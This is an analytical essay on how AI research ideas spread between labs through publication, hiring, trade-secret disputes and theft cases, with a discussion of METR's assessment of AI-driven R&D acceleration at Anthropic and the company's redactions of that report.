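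Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a group that included many former OpenAI employees, shows how far experienced people can take a new company. By 2023 its Claude 2 model had the third-largest training run that Cottier and colleagues knew of, at an estimated fifth of GPT-4's compute. The founders could not take OpenAI's code with them, but they knew how to plan a large training run and which problems to expect. They also had to raise a great deal of money, so the two years reflect the time spent on fundraising as well as the transfer of know-how.

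Meta tried to acquire such experience by recruiting heavily from other leading labs in mid-2025 for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Around nine months later, in April 2026, it released Muse Spark, which came within four months of the best public model on Epoch's index. That is a respectable result, but hiring may not be the main cause. Meta also has large numbers of chips and could use them more aggressively than before. Cottier and colleagues estimate that until 2023 its largest known training runs had never used more than a sixth of the frontier's compute. The hiring also did not put Meta ahead of the labs it had recruited from, which is what one would expect if new employees bring what their old labs knew when they left.

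Some researchers also leave rich labs for poorer ones. Epoch AI cites researchers who went from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But Epoch also notes that Chinese researchers who join US institutions mostly stay, and that labs in the San Francisco Bay Area probably gain the most from being near each other. Hiring should therefore do more to keep the leading US labs level with each other than to help Chinese labs catch up with them. The measured gaps fit this pattern, though differences in compute would produce the same pattern.

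### xAI's lawsuits

Labs try to stop departing staff from taking knowledge with them. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, lists model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts and know-how as trade secrets. xAI's employment contract requires staff to return all confidential material when they leave and delete their own copies. The company alleges that Li copied files to a personal account on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He was selling shares worth about $7 million at the time. Li has denied wrongdoing.

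*Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the files apparently included xAI's whole source code. A court order then stopped Li from taking the job, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Another engineer, who did join OpenAI, said that before starting he had deleted the files he took. Neither case indicates what a competitor could have done with the code.

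xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, and might give it an insurmountable advantage. Its own history makes this hard to believe. According to the same complaint, xAI entered the market in November 2023 and had one of the most advanced models in the world by the summer of 2025. A newcomer could hardly have done that in under two years if the established labs' private code had been decisive. Money for chips helped, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for the amount of compute they used.

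xAI also sued OpenAI itself, after eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged any theft or used any secrets. xAI then concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4.

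Lin dismissed this version for good on 15 June. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*) and that merely receiving information was not misappropriation (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million towards OpenAI's legal costs. The separate suit against Li was still pending in June.

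The presentation matters more than the files for the spread of ideas. An experienced engineer can explain in an hour which methods worked, and the ruling gives considerable protection to a lab that listens without asking for secrets.

Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026. In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

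### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

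A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government put sanctions on Ding's company and on four entities connected with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, which it accused of taking part in the theft or supporting it (Voice of America, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*,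 2026).

Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. No public evidence shows that anyone used the documents to build a computer.

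The Ding case is weak evidence that theft in general is ineffective, because the outcome may have depended as much on what Ding took as on Ding himself. To use his files, which described machinery, a company would have needed chip designers, a manufacturer able to make the chips, and engineers to adapt the software. A training trick that fits in a few lines of code requires none of these, and a thief could remember it without copying a file.

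### How long the known cases took

The delays in the table run from different starting points, because outsiders often know when a lab announced a discovery but not when the lab made it.

| Case | Channel | Time to use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Publication | 12 months from Google's paper to OpenAI's first GPT |
| GRPO | Publication | 7 months from DeepSeek's paper to Alibaba's model |
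| MLA | Publication | 14 months from DeepSeek's paper to Kimi K2 |
| Chinchilla result | Separate discovery, or movement of staff | Two rivals had it before DeepMind's paper |
| o1 | Imitation | At least 14 months from discovery to R1, and 4 from release |
| AlphaFold 2 | Imitation | 7 months from demonstration to a weaker version |
| Anthropic's founding | Hiring | About 2 years to the third-largest known training run |
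| Meta's recruitment | Hiring | About 9 months to a model 3.6 months behind |
| Google's files (Ding) | Theft | No known use |
| xAI's files (Li) | Alleged theft | No known use |

In these cases, ideas did not spread much faster through publication than through imitation. A paper saves a competitor the search for a method, but the competitor still has to test it, train a model and decide that the change is worth making. The 14 months before MLA appeared in Kimi K2 probably reflect Moonshot's own schedule more than any difficulty in understanding the method.

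Dividing 12 months by the average delay gives a rough value for δ. If a leader's ideas take a year on average to reach a follower, δ is about 1, between the 0.5 and 2 used in the earlier examples. At that rate, a leader whose own research is permanently twice as productive as its follower's would eventually hold a steady lead of six months.

The true rate is probably lower, because the table leaves out ideas that stayed secret. It includes an idea only if someone published it, matched it in public or went to court over it. Suppose four ideas in five reach rivals after a year and the fifth stays secret for six years. Based on the first four alone, δ would be 1. The average delay across all five is two years, so δ is 0.5, and the leader's settled lead in ideas, measured in logarithms, is twice as large as it would be if δ were 1.

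Some ideas spread without anyone outside noticing. A researcher may mention a result to a friend at another lab, or a thief more careful than Ding may go undetected. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that even when a company suspects theft, it is difficult to prove that a competitor's AI system used the stolen material. Unnoticed leaks would make δ higher than the table suggests.

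The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different kinds of knowledge. Gossip is more likely to spread tricks that people can explain in a sentence. Labs are most likely to keep secret what outsiders can't learn from a product and employees can't repeat from memory, such as data mixtures, training environments and full records of failed experiments.

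## What surveys, insiders and outside evaluators report

Recorded cases of ideas moving between AI labs leave out secrets that never got out and leaks that nobody noticed. Companies and their employees know more about both. For decades, economists have asked firms in other industries about leaks, and in 2026 METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research data.

### How soon rivals learn in other industries

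In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technology leaked to rivals. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

If a year is the average delay, δ is 1, the same as the rough value from the AI cases. But Mansfield measured the time until rivals had the information, while most of the AI cases cover the time until a rival used it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long researchers take to cite each other's work, which is closer to measuring use. Between firms, the most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific findings and 4.8 years for technology.

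Delays of that length would give a δ of about 0.3 for science and 0.2 for technology. A leader whose own research was permanently twice as productive as its follower's would then have a steady lead of 1.7 to 2.4 years. Leading AI labs are only months apart, so either ideas spread faster between them or none of them has had such an advantage for long. Citation delays also include the time to do and publish new research, so they are longer than the delay before a rival first uses an idea.

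*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports results from a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. To protect their ideas, firms in most industries emphasized secrecy and lead time (the head start from being first) the most and patents the least. Secrecy had become more important since an earlier survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987).

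These answers weaken Romer's reason for assuming that researchers can learn from everyone's ideas. He had patents in mind, and a patent requires its owner to describe the invention publicly. A firm that chooses secrecy instead publishes no such description. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on this trade-off between disclosure and secrecy. Yet Mansfield's figures suggest that rivals often find out a firm's secrets anyway, so a shared stock of ideas can still be a fair approximation for an economy over decades.

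Learning about a rival's technology matters only if it improves one's own. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated how much US firms gain from each other's research. A competitor's research can help a firm by producing useful ideas and hurt it by taking away customers. To separate these effects, they counted firms as close in technology if they patented in the same fields, and close in the market if they sold in the same industries. Overall, the gain from ideas was larger than the loss from competition, and society's return on a firm's research was at least twice the firm's own return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, estimated that society's return was about four times the firm's, and found spillovers as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

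These averages may not hold for AI labs, which are unusually close in both technology and markets. Anthropic probably gets more ideas from OpenAI's research than a typical firm gets from another firm's, and probably also loses more customers because of it. The four-to-one ratio also includes gains to firms throughout the economy. If a drug company benefits from a lab's discovery, society gains, but the lab's lead over other labs stays the same.

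Mansfield's one-year delay could be too short for AI, because a manufacturer can buy a competitor's machine and take it apart, while someone who pays to use an AI model sees its answers but not how the lab trained it. The delay could also be too long, because a lab that learns a new training method doesn't have to build a factory to use it.

### What inside information is worth

In a Redwood Research post written with Anders, Buck estimates what an outsider would gain from a job inside a frontier AI company. He guesses that access to one company's private information would be as useful as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The AI company employees he asked gave similar answers, though he did not run a formal survey.

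If efficiency triples each year, 2.5 months of progress raises it by 26%. But Buck's estimate does not mean that a lab is 26% ahead of its competitors. He values information by how much it helps him make AI go well, while a competitor would value it by how much it improves a model. He also compares one company's secrets with 2.5 months of news about the whole field. A company could keep a valuable method hidden for years and the estimate could still be 2.5 months.

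Buck is also unusually well informed for an outsider. He often talks to researchers at AI companies, and some occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important proprietary information. For someone without those contacts, a job at a lab would be worth more than 2.5 months. Companies also keep some information from their own employees. Buck thinks working as a technical employee would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

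He ranks algorithms and model architecture as the least important kind of inside knowledge. He would learn more from seeing how companies train models to behave as intended and from knowing early what new models can do. He ranks architecture and algorithms low partly because most of what people know about the risk of misaligned AI does not depend on the details of training. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in architecture since the first GPT model matter for understanding alignment. This gives safety researchers good reason to care less about these secrets, but a competitor would still pay a lot for a method that halves the cost of training.

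His other reason, which does bear on competition, is that he doubts AI companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. He adds in a footnote that developers probably trained the open models with a lot of distillation, so the gap in capability understates the gap in algorithms.

This caveat could matter a great deal. Suppose distillation cuts a developer's training compute to a third, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. When effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, that saving equals about five months of growth. A developer that is four months behind with distillation would be about nine months behind without it.

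Buck suspects that companies now have fewer important secrets than when OpenAI was hiding its work on reasoning models. He also thinks that frontier companies have little knowledge in common that outsiders lack, so what an employee knows and outsiders don't is mostly about their own company. The Chinchilla result, which three labs knew before it was public, is an exception.

He expects the advantage of insiders to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. It could grow again if one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it safely ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models, and gossip might stop. Companies may also sell more finished applications, which reveal less about the models inside them.

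Even a constant delay of 2.5 months would matter more if progress sped up. New laws could reduce some of the secrecy. California already requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally. But those reports go to a state office and cover risks, so they would do little to help a competitor copy a training method.

### Know-how that money may not buy

Estimates of secret information arguably leave out much of what keeps a lab ahead. Established labs have experienced teams, internal software tools, working habits and relationships with suppliers, in addition to the chips, data and staff that anyone with enough money could in principle acquire to run a known algorithm. Outsiders can't easily see these advantages, and a new lab may not know what it lacks. Training a large model also requires several specialised teams to coordinate their work, which probably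 gets harder as models become more complex.

Manufacturers had similar advantages. Cohen and colleagues list marketing and manufacturing capabilities, along with secrecy, lead time and patents, among the ways firms protected the profits from their inventions. A competitor that knew exactly how a product worked might still be unable to make or sell it as cheaply.

Such know-how acts like extra research effort every year, so it can keep a lab ahead in ideas even when no single secret is worth much.

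The early history of large language models suggests that the barrier to training them was low for people with experience. Anthropic's founders took less than a year to build the infrastructure for training large models. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers with little money, trained and released a model with 20 billion parameters by early 2022. Even without a large lab's organisation, the group contributed an idea that a large lab used. Google's PaLM, released two months later and 27 times as large, ran two of the transformer's main components side by side instead of one after the other, as EleutherAI's models already did.

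Those examples come from a time when models were much simpler to train. xAI's rise in under two years is more recent, but xAI had a lot of money and could hire people who had learned their skills elsewhere. None of these cases shows how long a competent competitor would need to match a leader's whole organisation, rather than build one good model.

If AI systems take over the research, more of this know-how will probably be in files, which a thief can copy more easily than a team's skills.

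### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more inside information than any other public evidence about a lab's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

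Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did receive the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. It could therefore measure progress from when a model became available inside the company, even if the public never got it.

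METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
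| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Brinsa reports that METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the wider range in the third row is a better guide. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further gains harder to measure.

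Recent unreleased models strengthen the case that the acceleration is real, because they fit a lasting change in pace better than a single jump. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue there was only a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos Preview.

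### Whether Anthropic is pulling away

The figure of 1.4 for all developers might suggest that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, exaggerating its later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make scores from different companies hard to combine. Neither explanation requires Anthropic to have private ideas.

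Even if the difference were real, it would be modest. Suppose Anthropic and a rival used to progress at the same pace, and Anthropic then became 2 times as fast and the rival 1.4 times as fast. After a year, Anthropic would be ahead by 0.6 years of progress at the old pace, which it now makes in 3.6 months. Public scores show no such lead. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were within two months of each other on Epoch's index, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Their unreleased models may be further apart.

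METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. If the pace is anywhere in METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to between 1.2 and 2.6 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

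The 80% is not the share of progress that comes from private ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Some of those ideas may come from papers or rivals' open models, so AI could help Anthropic absorb outside research as well as do its own. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and new employees bring ideas with them. METR's public figures measure how fast Anthropic's models improve, whatever the source.

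### How much faster the idea stock may be growing

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a doubled pace of progress implies Anthropic's algorithms are improving at more than twice their old rate. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the acceleration in effective compute. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts.

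Let g_K be the growth rate of training compute, g_A the old growth rate of the idea stock, and m the factor by which idea growth has sped up. If effective compute now grows at twice its old rate, then:

g_K + m g_A = 2(g_K + g_A), so m = 2 + g_K/g_A

Cotra puts m at perhaps 2.5 to 3. The figures cited earlier, a four- to fivefold annual rise in compute and a tripling of efficiency, give an m of 3.3 to 3.5, which would mean that Anthropic's efficiency improves about 36- to 45-fold a year. At that rate, keeping a new method from rivals for six months would give a six- to sevenfold lead in efficiency, compared with 1.7-fold at the old pace. This calculation assumes that index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which may not hold when benchmarks are close to saturation.

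Cotra then estimates how much AI must be adding to research labour. If labour and experiments each have half the weight, labour must rise by a factor of m². She uses a range of 2 to 3 for m to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, which gives a four- to ninefold rise. Faster progress also uses up ideas faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. She settles on about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

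Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls. In October, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The poll's match with a calculation that assumes a weight of one half may well be luck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives firmer evidence, reporting that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. However, code is an input to research, and more of it does not guarantee proportionally more discoveries.

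If METR is right about AI's share, the result is also evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. One of Whitfill and Wu's two models implied that it hardly can, in which case extra AI labour could not have raised the pace much. The higher estimate of substitution fits METR's findings better. But Anthropic may also have moved more of its chips to experiments, and its AI systems may help researchers learn more from each experiment. METR saw details about bottlenecks that could help settle this, but Anthropic redacted them.

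### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", in METR's words. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues say estimates of algorithmic progress inside labs are among the data researchers most need.

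Anthropic had already published a less informative version of its own estimates. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One private indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned this in November.

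Anthropic has since defended the redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the unredacted report to a House of Commons committee. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the omitted information was "highly commercially sensitive". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

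Anthropic evidently believes that its competitors don't know what it removed and that learning it would help them. This is plausible even though estimates of progress don't explain how to achieve it. If the redacted data showed that most recent gains came from one stage of training, a rival could move its researchers to that stage before it knew any of the methods. Part of the benefit of secrecy may already be gone, because every lab can learn from METR's published conclusion that a doubling of the pace is probably achievable.

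The redactions do not show how much the secrets are worth, because "could accelerate" would be true of a detail that saved a competitor a week as well as one that saved it a year. A company also has reason to redact too much. For example, if hiding a detail costs it $1 million in lost trust and revealing a detail useful to rivals costs it $100 million, the company should hide anything with more than a 1% chance of being useful to them.

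Anthropic also cannot be sure what its competitors know. OpenAI wrongly assumed that other labs knew about its reasoning technique, and Anthropic could be making the opposite mistake by assuming that other labs don't know things they do. An evaluator with similar access to a second lab could test this by checking how much of the redacted material that lab already knew.
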